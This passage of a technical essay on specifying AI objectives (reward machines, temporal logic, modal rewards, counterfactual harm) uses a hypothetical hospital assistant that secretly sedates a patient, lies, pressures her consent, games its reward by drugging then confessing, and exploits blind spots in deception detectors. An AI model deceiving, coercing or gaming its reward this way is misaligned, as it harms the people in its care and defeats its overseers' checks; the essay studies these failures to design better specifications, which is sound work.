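- δᵣ(u, σ), a reward function that gives a number from the same two inputs.

The events come from a labelling function L(s, a, s′), which returns the set σ of events that occurred in a single step in the environment. When the assistant's action a changes the world from s to s′, the machine outputs the reward δᵣ(u, σ) and moves from state u to δᵤ(u, σ).

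A reward machine with only one memory state can express any ordinary state-based reward under a fuller definition, in which each memory state supplies a reward function R(s, a, s′) instead of a number for each set of events.

### A machine for undisclosed deception

The patient wanted the assistant to go through the record of the night with her if it had secretly drugged her, and otherwise just to serve breakfast. No state-based reward could express this when the state omitted the dose. A reward machine with three memory states can. Each cell below gives the next memory state and the reward:

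| Memory state | Secret dose | Review of the record | Discharge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No deception (start) | Undisclosed, 0 | No deception, −1 | End, 10 |
| Undisclosed deception | Undisclosed, 0 | Disclosed, 0 | End, 2 |
| Disclosed deception | Undisclosed, 0 | Disclosed, 0 | End, 7 |

Other events, such as talking or breakfast, change nothing and pay nothing.

Suppose the assistant talks with the patient until she sleeps, serves breakfast and sends her home. The machine stays in "no deception" throughout and pays 10 at discharge. If the assistant doses her tea instead, the machine moves to "undisclosed deception", stays there during breakfast and pays 2 at discharge. In both cases she arrives home rested, with no drug in her blood and believing that nobody gave her one. With γ = 0.9 and the three events at steps 0, 1 and 2, the returns are 8.1 and 1.62. Adding the two sequences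 that include a review gives:

| | Breakfast only | Review of the record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Talked | 8.1 | 7.2 |
| Secretly sedated | 1.62 | 5.67 |

Breakfast alone is better after talking, and the review is better after the sedative, as the patient wanted. The designer still has to choose the reward values carefully. If discharge after a disclosed deception earned a reward of 12 instead of 7, that sequence would return 9.72, and the assistant would maximize its return by drugging patients and then confessing.

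To use ordinary learning algorithms, the designer combines the machine with the environment. The new state is the pair (s, u), where s is the state of the world and u is the memory state. If the world moves from s to s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), the pair moves to (s′, u′) with the same probability when u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and with probability 0 for any other u′. The reward, δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′)), depends only on the current pair and the step just taken, so it is state-based again. A ward with four states and this machine has 4 × 3 = 12 pairs. The assistant's policy must also take the memory state as an input, because without it the assistant could not tell which mornings need a review.

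### Learning to disclose without deceiving

An agent can learn by trial and error on the pairs alone, but this ignores useful information. Because the designer wrote the machine, the agent can calculate the reward the machine would have given in any memory state. Toro Icarte and colleagues use this in a method they call counterfactual experiences for reward machines. After every real step, the agent works out the reward and the next memory state for each possible current memory state, and learns from all of these results.

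Suppose the assistant reviews the record with a patient after an honest night and loses 1 point. It also learns that the same review would have moved the machine from "undisclosed" to "disclosed" if it had drugged her. It can therefore learn to disclose deception without ever deceiving anyone. The calculation is valid only if the world would have responded to the review in the same way had she been drugged. A drugged patient might react with anger, and if her reaction affects what happens next, the state of the world has to include whatever causes that reaction.

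Q-learning for reward machines, the 2018 method, uses the same idea but learns a separate set of values for each memory state. A third method splits the task into stages, one for each move between memory states, and learns to complete each stage as fast as possible.

Toro Icarte and colleagues compared several methods on a simulated cheetah-like robot with six joints. The robot had 1,000 steps to run back and forth between two points, and it earned a reward of 1,000 for each lap, minus a small penalty for using force. Over 20 runs, robots that learned from counterfactual experiences completed nine laps on average by the end of training. Robots that learned in stages completed about six, because they reached each turning point at full speed and overshot it. A standard algorithm without either method did no better than random after 30 million steps, which took more than three days of computation.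 The reward came only at the end of a lap, so the algorithm rarely earned anything to learn from.

These gains come from knowing the task's structure. They do not show that the machine describes the right task, and an assistant given a badly written machine would also learn the wrong behaviour faster.

### Promises without limit

The three-state machine treats one disclosed dose and twenty disclosed doses alike. A penalty of 4 for each dose would fix this without more memory, because the penalties add up in the return. Finite memory becomes a problem when the right reward for an event depends on a count with no upper limit. Toro Icarte and colleagues give the number of visits to a state as an example of what a reward machine cannot track.

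Suppose the assistant sometimes promises to phone the patient's daughter with news. The patient wants one call for each promise and no others, because needless calls alarm her daughter. A designer might try a reward of −1 for every promise and +1 for every call, so that the rewards for a kept promise sum to zero (without discounting). But the assistant could then gain reward by making calls it never promised.

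Adding memory states lets a reward machine distinguish more numbers of promises, but never all of them. There are N + 1 numbers from 0 to N, so a machine with N memory states must end up in the same state for at least two of them. Suppose they are three and seven. From then on, the machine gives the same rewards for the same events in both cases. If the state of the world does not record the promises either, the machine cannot rank three calls above seven when three were promised and also rank seven above three when seven were promised.

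If the assistant never has more than ten promised calls outstanding, eleven memory states are enough. Promises to do different things need far more states, because the machine has to track which ones are outstanding. Twenty different promises, each either outstanding or not, give 2²⁰ combinations, or more than a million. Any hospital stay of limited length has a finite number of possible histories, so some reward machine can always handle it, and the practical limit is the machine's size.

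*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack, a pile of symbols where the machine can read and remove only the top one. The machine can add a marker for each promise and remove one for each call, and any marker left at discharge means a broken promise. In one test with this structure, an agent had to observe event A until event B appeared, which happened after a random number of observations, and then observe event C as many times as it had observed A. An agent whose policy used only the top symbol learned the task.

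A stack also preserves order, so it suits obligations an agent must meet in reverse order. In another test, an agent had to find treasure in a maze and return by the same route. An agent that used only the top symbol of the stack learned this in mazes of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 cells. One that used the entire stack learned it only in the smallest maze, probably because it had to learn what to do for every possible stack.

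An agent sometimes needs to read more than the top symbol of the stack. In another test, agents had to order enough soap, but not too much, for one to five paint stains, and only the agent that could read the whole stack always ordered the right amount. Likewise, an assistant that knows only that it owes somebody a call cannot judge whether it has time to make all the calls it owes.

A single stack also fails if the assistant promises both calls and visits and may carry them out in any order, because the marker for a call may be beneath markers for visits. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) uses counters instead, so a designer could give each kind of promise its own counter. As Varricchione and colleagues point out, two counters are enough to express anything a computer can recognise, but some tasks then require a policy whose size grows exponentially with the length of the episode. Agents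 with counters solved only the smallest version of the maze, if any.

### Who detects the deception?

All these machines need events that are already labelled. In the standard test environment, a grid representing an office, an event such as "coffee" occurs when the agent enters a certain cell, so labelling takes a line of code. *Counting Reward Automata* assumes that the agent can detect the events. For objections to deception or drugging, detecting the events is most of the problem.

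By definition, the labelling function takes only one step as input, so if the current state omits the dose, it cannot label "you needed no medicine" as a lie. The function can return "dose" in the evening and "denial" in the morning, and the machine can combine the two to detect the lie. This works well for lies the designer has anticipated, but each additional fact the assistant might lie about needs its own detector and more memory.

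Other cases have no obvious event to detect. The assistant might say "you slept beautifully without any fuss" and let the patient conclude that she had no medicine. The statement is true, so a detector for false statements would miss the deception. A label for deception would have to depend on what she believes and whether the assistant's words led her to believe it. Even "secret dose" is hard to detect, because a camera can record a tablet going into the tea but not whether she agreed to it the day before. A reward machine is useful for setting the agent's reward once a deception has been detected, but detecting it is harder.

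One response is to learn the labels. Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, train a neural network to turn raw observations into symbols while also learning the automaton that reads them, guided only by the sequence of rewards the agent receives. They tested this on tasks in which an agent had to visit certain objects and sometimes avoid others, using either the agent's coordinates or 64 × 64 pixel images. The method generally did better than recurrent neural networks, which have memory but no explicit automaton. Its advantage was clearest when the agent had to avoid something, which they attribute to the immediate penalties for violations. One limitation is that they gave the system the correct number of symbols, which was five.

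A successful deception draws no immediate penalty. The method needs correct rewards during training, so someone must already have noticed and penalised enough of the deceptions. The method also learns whichever symbols best predict the rewards. If patients complain only about the lies they discover, it may learn a symbol for "discovered lie" but none for lying in general.

### When the detector makes mistakes

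Patients will also disagree about how much a deception matters, or give different ratings on different days. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025), which extends a 2022 paper, addresses this kind of noise. Suppose patients who learn that they were drugged rate their stay anywhere from 6 to 8. A method that infers an ordinary reward machine from these ratings will either find none that fits or add memory states to explain random variation. A stochastic reward machine instead assigns each transition a probability distribution over rewards.

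Corazza and colleagues prove that two such machines with the same average rewards have the same optimal policy, so the learner needs only the averages. But the method must be given how widely the rewards can vary, and the noise must not hide a real difference. If ratings are spread evenly from 0 to 10 for one kind of stay and from 1 to 2 for another, the method may fail to separate them even though their averages are 5 and 1.5.

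Mistaken labels do more damage than noisy ratings because they corrupt the machine's memory. Suppose a detector catches 99% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest statements. Over a stay with 200 honest statements and no lies, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. A machine that accepted every alarm would usually record an undisclosed deception even though the assistant had never lied.

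A better approach is to calculate the probability that an alarm is right. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) works through an example with a coffee detector that is 99% accurate in both directions. Only 2 of the 108 cells in the grid contain coffee, so when the detector fires, the probability that coffee is present is about 65%. If one statement in a thousand is a lie, a statement flagged by an equally accurate lie detector has only a 9% chance of being one. With this approach, the agent keeps a probability for each memory state instead of a single guess.

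Probabilities can also go wrong if the agent treats repeated errors as independent. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a mining robot that thinks a cell has a 30% chance of containing gold. If it digs there twice and counts each dig as fresh evidence, its estimate that it has found gold rises to 51%, although the second dig tells it nothing new. In the paper's experiments, a robot that reasoned this way dug repeatedly in the same cells. An assistant could make the same mistake with a vague confession. If the detector gives the confession a 30% chance of counting as full disclosure, making it five times would raise the estimate to 83%.

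Treating the most likely label as true led to a different failure. One simulated vehicle had to fetch a package and return home, with a delayed penalty for running a red light. Its camera faced forwards, so it could not see the light when it reversed into the junction. The light was red less than half the time, so the vehicle's best guess was always that it had committed no violation, and it learned to reverse through the junction. The training rewards came from the true labels, so the vehicle was still penalised for its violations. An assistant whose rewards came from the detector would have an even stronger incentive to act where the detector works badly.

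Li and colleagues got the best results by training a model to estimate the memory state from the entire history. In all four of their environments, agents with this model did about as well as agents that knew the true labels. In the three more complex environments, the model learned from 2,000 episodes labelled with the correct memory state. They warn that the model may do badly when some transitions are too rare to provide enough examples. Labelled examples of undisclosed deception are likely to be too rare, since the people who would label them may have been deceived as well.

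They also asked GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, to identify the colour of the vehicle's cell in an image, and it was nearly as effective as a detector trained for the task. This suggests that designers will not always have to build a detector for each event. Unlike the colour of a cell in an image, though, a patient's consent may not be visible in anything the model receives.

Parac and colleagues studied a harder problem, in which the agent must learn the reward machine itself from unreliable labels. In most of their tests, only the detector for the first event in the task was noisy. When its detections were right 90% of the time, the agents did about as well as agents given a correct, handwritten machine. At 80%, they still solved most tasks but did worse on the hardest one in the office grid. An earlier method that ignored the noise deteriorated badly at both levels.

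Agents whose detectors were right 80% of the time did well on tasks with up to three steps, slightly worse with four and drastically worse with five. If each of five labels has an independent 80% chance of being right, all five are right only 33% of the time. An objection such as "you promised, then you broke the promise, then you denied having made it" already needs three correct labels.

Parac and colleagues also replaced the artificial noise with simple classifiers trained on 1,000 episodes. They measured each classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of events it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1. The average was 0.95 for collecting mail but only 0.59 for breaking a decoration, the one event the agent was supposed to avoid. Even with the correct reward machine written by hand, the agent fell short of the best possible performance.

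In all of these tests, the agent knew for certain when an episode had ended and whether it had succeeded. Parac and colleagues consider this reasonable where a supervisor, such as a person, can judge the result accurately. Knowing the result lets the agent notice when its labels or its machine must be wrong, for instance when the supervisor confirms that the coffee has arrived but the machine has no record of anyone collecting it. A supervisor who sees a rested patient going home cannot tell from that whether the assistant drugged her.

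## What can temporal logic say about deception and consent?

Once a labelling function reports which events have occurred, a designer can state the patient's demands as rules about those events instead of giving each event a number. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for such rules, which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for checking computer programs. A formula is true or false of one infinite sequence of steps. It combines events with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "if … then" (→) and four temporal operators:

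| Operator | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| X a | a holds at the next step |
| G a | a holds now and at every later step ("always") |
| F a | a holds now or at some later step ("eventually") |
| a U b | b holds now or later, and a holds at every step until then ("until") |

Three of the patient's demands then become:

- Never drug me secretly: G ¬drug
- Do not treat me until I consent: ¬treat U consent
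- Eventually disclose every deception: G (deceive → F disclose)

Consider three hospital stays, with no further events after the ones listed.

- Stay A: the patient consents to a tablet. The assistant gives it to her, falsely tells her that it has no side effects, and later corrects this.
- Stay B: the assistant secretly sedates her and tells her the next morning. She then consents to further treatment.
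- Stay C: the assistant falsely says that a doctor is on the way and never corrects this. Nobody treats her or asks for her consent.

| Formula | Stay A | Stay B | Stay C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G ¬drug | true | false | true |
| ¬treat U consent | true | false | false |
| G (deceive → F disclose) | true | true | false |

Stay B satisfies the last formula, which requires a disclosure at or after every step that contains a deception. The secret dose is the only deception, and a disclosure comes the next morning.

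The middle formula is false of stay C, even though nobody treated the patient without her consent, because a U b is true only if b eventually happens. The formula therefore requires her to consent, and an assistant that followed it would have a reason to press her until she agreed. The intended rule is (¬treat U consent) ∨ G ¬treat, which is also true if she never consents and is never treated. Under this rule, a single consent still permits all later treatment, so a right to withdraw consent needs a further rule.

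LTL can also express the patient's wish that the assistant wake her if and only if it promised to. Subramani and colleagues prove that both LTL and reward machines can express a preference with this "exclusive or" pattern in an environment where no state-based reward can.

### From a formula to a policy

Standard software translates LTL formulas into automata. The disclosure rule needs only two memory states, "clear" and "owing". The automaton starts in "clear", moves to "owing" when a deception occurs without a disclosure, and returns to "clear" at the next disclosure. It accepts a sequence if it visits "clear" infinitely often, which it does exactly when a disclosure follows every deception.

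The designer then pairs the automaton's memory with the state of the world, as with a reward machine. A policy's score is the probability that the automaton accepts the resulting sequence. In a finite environment, an agent whose actions depend only on the current pair eventually enters a group of pairs that it keeps revisiting and never leaves. Its score is therefore the probability that this group includes a pair containing "clear". If the designer knows the transition probabilities, a computer can find the best policy in time polynomial in the number of pairs, as Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi explain in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023).

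Suppose the assistant has deceived the patient, and each night there is a 10% chance that she moves out of its reach. Disclosing today scores 1, tomorrow 0.9, and in a week 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. Without that risk, disclosing today and disclosing in ten years both score 1, because "eventually" sets no deadline. A designer who wants disclosure within two steps has to write G (deceive → (disclose ∨ X disclose ∨ XX disclose)).

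### One lie or twenty

A formula is either true or false, so it can't represent how serious a violation is. For some objections this is about right. If the patient asks the assistant never to tell her employer about her diagnosis, G ¬tell fits her objection well, because the first disclosure does nearly all the damage.

Temporal logic represents lying poorly. The formula G ¬lie ("never lie") is as false after one lie as after twenty, so it gives an assistant that has lied once no further reason to be honest. It also treats a lie about the lunch menu the same as a lie about cancer.

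LTL also can't specify how much honesty to trade for help, but this doesn't give honesty strict priority. If G ¬lie is the whole objective, an assistant that does nothing fully satisfies it. If the designer adds help, as in G ¬lie ∧ F rested, the agent maximises the probability that both parts are true. Suppose one approach never involves lying and gets the patient rested 60% of the time. Another carries a 10% risk of a lie but gets her rested in 95% of the cases without one. The second satisfies both parts with probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5%, so the agent chooses it despite the risk of lying.

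A different problem arises with "don't deceive me, but if you do, tell me". The obvious translation is

G ¬deceive ∧ G (deceive → F disclose)

If the first part is true, there are no deceptions to disclose, so the second part is automatically true. If the first part is false, so is the whole formula. The second part therefore never changes whether the formula is true, and an assistant that has already deceived the patient gains nothing by telling her. Philosophers use the term "contrary-to-duty obligation" for a duty that applies only after a violation. The reward machine with three memory states handled this case by assigning different rewards to disclosed and undisclosed deception.

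Daniel Kasenberg and Matthias Scheutz (2018) addressed conflicts between LTL norms by giving each norm a weight. In a simulated vacuum-cleaning task, their agent kept the weighted sum of its violations as low as it could. If not deceiving had a weight of 3 and disclosing a weight of 2, honesty would score 0, a disclosed deception 3 and a hidden one 5, which matches the patient's order of preference. But the weights again set how much one violation counts against another, and the designer has to choose them.

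Emery Neufeld and colleagues (2021) instead placed a supervisor between a trained agent and its environment. The supervisor used deontic logic, a logic of obligations and permissions, to remove forbidden moves before the agent chose one. They tested it on a "vegan" version of the video game Pac-Man, in which the player must not eat ghosts although the game awards points for it. If every available move broke a norm, the supervisor searched for the least bad one. This handles unavoidable violations better than a single LTL formula does. However, a game program can detect exactly when Pac-Man eats a ghost, and no comparable test exists for deception.

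### Why "always" is hard to learn

A real assistant would have to learn the transition probabilities from experience. The usual standard is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. For any ε and δ that the user picks, the algorithm must come within ε of the best possible score with probability at least 1 − δ, using a number of samples polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

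*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that an LTL formula meets this standard in all environments if and only if it is finitary, meaning that its truth can always be determined within some fixed number of steps. None of the patient's three demands is finitary, since a secret dose or an overdue disclosure could always come later.

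Their argument uses two environments that look alike. Suppose the assistant must use one of two record systems every night. One has a small probability p per night of locking in correct records for good. The other has the same probability of locking in false records, which would mislead the patient forever. Two hospitals differ only in which system is which. Until the assistant has seen a lock-in, it cannot tell which hospital it is in, and any policy's chances of success in the two hospitals add up to 1. It therefore needs at least

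N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. For a 90% chance of learning a good policy (δ = 0.1), that means 161 samples if p is 1%, 1,609 if p is 0.1% and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. The assistant does not know p, so no finite number of samples is certain to be enough.

A small p matters this much only because the formula covers an infinite future. Over 100 nights, a one-in-a-million nightly risk adds up to about 0.01%, but over infinitely many nights a failure is certain. The theorem is therefore less of a problem for a hospital stay than for an assistant that runs indefinitely. The formula "Never drug me during these 100 nights" is finitary, and Yang and colleagues prove that every finitary formula has a PAC algorithm.

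They also tested several existing algorithms for LTL objectives. As the crucial transition became rarer, the algorithms needed many more samples to reach a near-optimal policy 90% of the time, as the theorem predicts.

Guarantees for infinite futures are possible if the designer knows more about the environment. Perez and colleagues assume a known bound on the ε-recurrence time, which is roughly how long one must watch a run to learn, with probability at least 1 − ε, which states it will keep returning to forever. Given this bound, their algorithm needs only polynomially many samples. It treats every insufficiently tested action as if it guaranteed success, which encourages the agent to try it, and it stops when its policy no longer leads to such actions.

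If the designer knows only the smallest nonzero transition probability, p_min, Perez and colleagues give an upper limit on the recurrence time:

T ≤ 2·|S|·log(ε/2) / log(1 − p_min^|S|)

Here |S| is the number of states. With four states and ε = 0.1, the limit is about 240,000 steps if p_min = 0.1 and about 2.4 billion if p_min = 0.01. These are worst cases, and many environments settle much faster. But the method learns about an action by taking it repeatedly, so an assistant that did not yet know which answers mislead patients would have to try them, which is acceptable in a simulator but not with patients on a ward.

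### Translating formulas into rewards

Most reinforcement learning software maximises rewards, so designers would like to convert a formula into a reward and use existing methods. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, ask when the conversion preserves the goal. They require every policy that is optimal for the reward to be optimal for the formula, whatever the transition probabilities are.

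With discounted rewards, this is impossible even for "eventually". Suppose the patient has gone home without learning of a deception. The assistant can make a single attempt to contact her tomorrow, which succeeds with probability 0.9 and rules out any further attempts. Or it can send a letter every day until one reaches her. Under F disclose, the letters are better, because one of them eventually arrives. A reward of 1 for disclosure gives a different answer in some cases:

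| Objective | Single attempt | Letters, each with a 5% chance | Letters, each with a 0.01% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of F disclose | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward with γ = 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.001 |
| Reward with γ = 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.09 |

Raising the discount factor fixes the middle column but not the last. For any fixed discount factor below 1, a slow enough route to certain success scores lower than a quick gamble. Alur and colleagues prove that changing the reward cannot avoid this, even if the reward depends on the whole history. The patient might also prefer the quick gamble here, since letters with a 0.01% daily chance of reaching her take 27 years on average to arrive.

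An alternative is to maximise the long-run average reward per step. If a reward machine gives a reward of 1 at every step after the disclosure, the long-run average is 1 if the disclosure happens and 0 if it does not, so its expected value equals the probability of F disclose. Recurring duties are harder to capture this way. An assistant that owes the patient a disclosure on 999 days out of 1,000 can still satisfy the rule that it must eventually disclose every deception, but an average reward for being "clear" would give it only 0.001.

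Alur and colleagues prove that no single reward machine that reads only event labels works in every environment for "infinitely often". They leave open whether a machine tailored to the environment's states and actions could work. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) proves that such a machine exists for every LTL formula, and that a reward without memory is not enough in general. It also proves that an algorithm can learn any LTL objective in the limit, meaning that its policy's score approaches the best possible as experience grows without bound. This doesn't contradict Yang and colleagues' result, because it sets no limit on how long learning takes.

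Other translations use discounted rewards and work if the discount factor is close enough to 1, but how close it must be depends on the unknown transition probabilities. In *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, Shao (2025) considers existing guarantees impractical, partly because it is unclear how to choose settings like the discount factor. Shao develops an algorithm that needs fewer samples.

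### Comparing 17 ways to state a goal

Subramani and colleagues compared 17 formalisms, or ways of specifying an objective, and found that LTL and reward machines can each express rankings of policies that the other cannot. Their conclusion differs from the common description of LTL as more expressive than state-based rewards, which Abel and Ho also use. Subramani and colleagues checked all 289 ordered pairs of formalisms. They counted one formalism as at least as expressive as another only if it can produce every ranking that the other can, in every finite environment. The policies may involve chance but depend only on the current state.

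An LTL formula cannot strictly rank three options when each leads to only one possible sequence of events. The formula is either true or false of each sequence, so at least two options must tie. It therefore cannot match the state-based reward's ranking of talking first, lying awake second and the secret sedative last.

Reward machines cannot express some rankings based on "never". Suppose the assistant secretly drugs the patient each night with probability α, forever. G ¬drug gives a score of 1 if α is 0 and 0 for every α above 0, because the drugging is then certain to happen eventually. The expected return of a reward machine cannot jump like this. With a penalty of 1 for the first secret dose and γ = 0.9, an α of 0.001 lowers the expected return by only about 0.01, and this reduction shrinks towards 0 as α does. If a reward machine gave every α above 0 the same expected return, it would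 have to give α = 0 that return too, so it cannot reproduce the ranking given by G ¬drug.

The ranking that only LTL can express treats one secret dose every few years as no better than one every night, and few patients would want that. LTL also loses this advantage if the stay lasts at most H steps. A reward machine with enough memory can then run the formula's automaton and give a reward of 1 at step H if the formula is true. Its expected return is γᴴ times the probability that the formula is true, so it ranks all policies exactly as the formula does. For stays of limited length, reward machines can therefore express everything that LTL can, and can also represent some wrongs as worse than others.

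The apparent conflict with Abel and Ho comes from different standards. LTL can identify patterns of behaviour that no state-based reward can, such as waking the patient if and only if the assistant promised to. State-based rewards can distinguish more finely among the remaining policies. Alur and colleagues use a third standard, which considers only the optimal policies but requires one translation to work for all transition probabilities.

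The most expressive formalisms in the comparison rank policies directly, or rank the probability distributions over trajectories that policies produce. Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of these is practical to optimise in general, though they did not study this. One highly expressive formalism combines several state-based rewards, but it may need a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state, or 10 million rewards for a ward with 1,000 states and ten actions. Another relies on encoding an entire trajectory in a single number, which can require more precision than a computer has.

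On consent, LTL has the same limit as rewards over histories. A formula can require the assistant to ask before it treats the patient, but it cannot express her complaint that she would have refused if asked.

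## Which objections turn on what would have happened otherwise?

Suppose the hospital requires the assistant to ask before it treats anyone. One evening it offers the patient a sedative, she says yes, and it gives her the tablet. If she had said no, it would have crushed the tablet into her tea. She agreed to the drug and slept well, but if she learns what the assistant would have done, she may object that she could not have refused.

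A better assistant would have put the tablet away if she had said no. Because she said yes, both assistants produce the same sequence of events, so no history-based reward or LTL formula can distinguish the two evenings.

Some other patients will refuse, and a designer can penalise the assistant for treating them anyway. If 5% of patients refuse and the assistant loses 10 points for each forced treatment, ignoring refusals loses it 0.5 points per evening on average. The assistant can also reduce this penalty by making refusals rarer. If it learns to ask so persuasively that only one patient in 1,000 refuses, the average penalty falls to 0.01 points, even though patients are no more able to refuse than before.

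Whether she could have refused depends on the assistant's policy. Whether anyone could have woken her in a fire depends on the drug and on what the pharmacy stocks. Whether she would have agreed had she known about a side effect depends on her, and is the hardest of the three to check.

### Could the assistant have woken her?

Skalse and Abate's modal rewards, written R◇(s, a, τ), take the transition probabilities τ as an input, so they can depend on what was possible in the environment, even if it never happened.

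Suppose the patient asks for a sedative, and two hospitals both forbid the assistant to put anyone into a sleep from which it could not wake them. At one hospital, the antidote works at once. At the other, an antidote with the same label no longer works. No alarm goes off at either hospital, so nobody uses the antidote. Under the rule, giving the sedative is better than leaving her awake if the antidote works, and worse if it doesn't.

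No ordinary reward gives both rankings. Giving the sedative and letting her sleep leads to the same events in both hospitals, and so does leaving her awake. Each policy therefore has the same return in both hospitals, so their ranking cannot change.

Skalse and Abate prove that in any one known environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies exactly as the modal reward does. The designer puts the known transition probabilities into R◇, which leaves a function of the state and action alone. In the example, the designer would penalise sedation only in the hospital with the useless antidote. They also prove that no single ordinary reward matches the modal reward in every environment, unless the modal reward is "vacuous", meaning that some ordinary reward gives the same rankings whatever the transition probabilities are. This second result follows directly from the definition of "vacuous", so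 the evidence that ordinary rewards are limited comes from the fact that natural instructions, like the one about the antidote, are not vacuous.

How much this matters depends on what the designer knows. Skalse and Abate object that writing a separate reward for each environment is laborious. For example, if the agent must always be able to return to its starting state, the designer must list by hand every state from which it can return. People use reinforcement learning largely to avoid needing such knowledge. A designer could instead add the antidote's condition to the state, so that an ordinary reward could penalise sedation whenever the antidote is useless. This works for every obstacle the designer has thought of, but would miss an unforeseen one, such as a jammed cupboard.

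LTL has the same limitation as ordinary rewards here because it describes only what actually happens. Computation tree logic (CTL) treats the future as a branching tree and adds the operators A, "on every path", and E, "on some path". Compare two formulas:

- LTL: G (asleep → F awake). Whenever she is asleep, she later wakes.
- CTL: AG (asleep → EX awake). In every situation that can arise in which she is asleep, some next step would wake her.

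The LTL formula is true in both hospitals, since she wakes in the morning in both, while the CTL formula is true only where the antidote works. But "on some path" is a weak condition. There is nearly always some possible future in which a patient refuses a drug, and that is little evidence of whether she would have refused.

Skalse and Abate also sketch a way to learn modal tasks but have not tested it. Alongside its main task, the agent learns how well it could do certain side tasks from each state. Suppose one side task gives a reward of 1 when the patient wakes, with a discount factor of 0.7. Its value is 1 if the antidote wakes her in one step, 0.49 if waking her takes three steps, and 0 if nothing can wake her. The main reward can then depend on this value. The agent must try the side task often enough to learn its value, though it does not have to wake her every night. An assistant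 that learned on a real ward would therefore have to wake some patients for practice.

These side tasks measure what the agent itself could do, not whether the patient could refuse, so the model would have to represent her choices in some other way.

### Comparing several runs

The assistant that ignores refusals behaves badly only in runs that did not happen that evening, so one way to judge it is to look at all the runs it can produce. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced a framework for this in computer security. A trace is the record of one run, and a trace property is a set of traces, such as all traces without a secret dose. An LTL formula defines a trace property. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, so whether a system satisfies it can depend on how the system's runs relate to one another.

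Suppose two sleeping tablets, A and B, are equally good, and the maker of one pays the hospital. Patients don't want the payment to influence the assistant's recommendation.

| Assistant | Recommends when A's maker pays | Recommends when B's maker pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always prefers A | A | A |
| Always prefers B | B | B |
| Follows the money | A | B |

The assistant whose recommendation depends on who pays has two possible runs. An assistant that always prefers A also produces one of them, and an assistant that always prefers B produces the other. Any rule that judges runs one at a time must therefore accept the biased assistant if it accepts both unbiased ones. A hyperproperty can rule out the biased assistant by requiring that any two runs with the same symptoms end in the same recommendation, whoever pays. Rules about equal treatment, such as waking two wards at the same time,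 are also hyperproperties. So are the service level agreements Clarkson and Schneider mention, which can limit a system's average response time.

Identical patients rarely appear under different sponsors, but a tester can copy the assistant's program, change only the sponsor's name and run it again. The same method can show what the assistant would have done if the patient had refused, as long as it behaves the same way in tests as in real use, but it can't show what the patient would have done in different circumstances.

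### Measuring counterfactual harm

Medicine often has to judge what would have happened to a person who cannot be rerun. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, consider a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. Both have a survival rate of 80%, because half of the patients whom the weaker treatment fails to cure recover anyway. Out of 100 patients:

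| | Survive | Die, and would have died untreated | Die, and would have lived untreated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treatment that cures 60% | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Treatment that cures 80% | 80 | 10 | 10 |

An objective that counts only survivors cannot distinguish between two treatments with the same survival rate, but Richens and colleagues point out that doctors favour the one that never itself kills a patient.

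To calculate the last column, they use a structural causal model. Each variable in such a model is a fixed function of its causes and a hidden noise term, which stands for everything else about the patient, such as an allergy. To find out what would have happened without treatment, one keeps the noise term the same, changes the action and calculates the outcome again. The harm of action a, in context x with outcome y, is

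h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

Here U is the patient's utility, ā is a default action such as no treatment, and the sum is over the outcomes y* that might have followed the default. Because of the maximum, a treatment counts as harmful only where the default would have left her better off. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the expected harm is 0 for the treatment that cures 60% and 0.1 for the one that cures 80%. An agent that maximises U − λh, with any λ above 0, chooses the harmless treatment.

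Penalising variance does not have the same effect as penalising counterfactual harm. In another of their examples, Alice has an investment with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it for a guaranteed $80, or make a trade that adds $10 to its return. An assistant that penalises variance always rescales or cancels the investment rather than adding the $10, however large the penalty is. An assistant that penalises counterfactual harm adds the $10 once the penalty's weight, λ, exceeds about 12, because that trade can't leave Alice worse off than she would have been otherwise.

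Richens and colleagues prove that the problem affects every "factual" objective, meaning one that depends only on the context, the action and the outcome. They call an action strictly harmful if some other action is at least as good for the patient on average and causes less expected harm. If the patient's utility depends enough on the outcome, then for every factual objective there is some change in how outcomes arise that makes it recommend strictly harmful actions, even if the agent retrains afterward.

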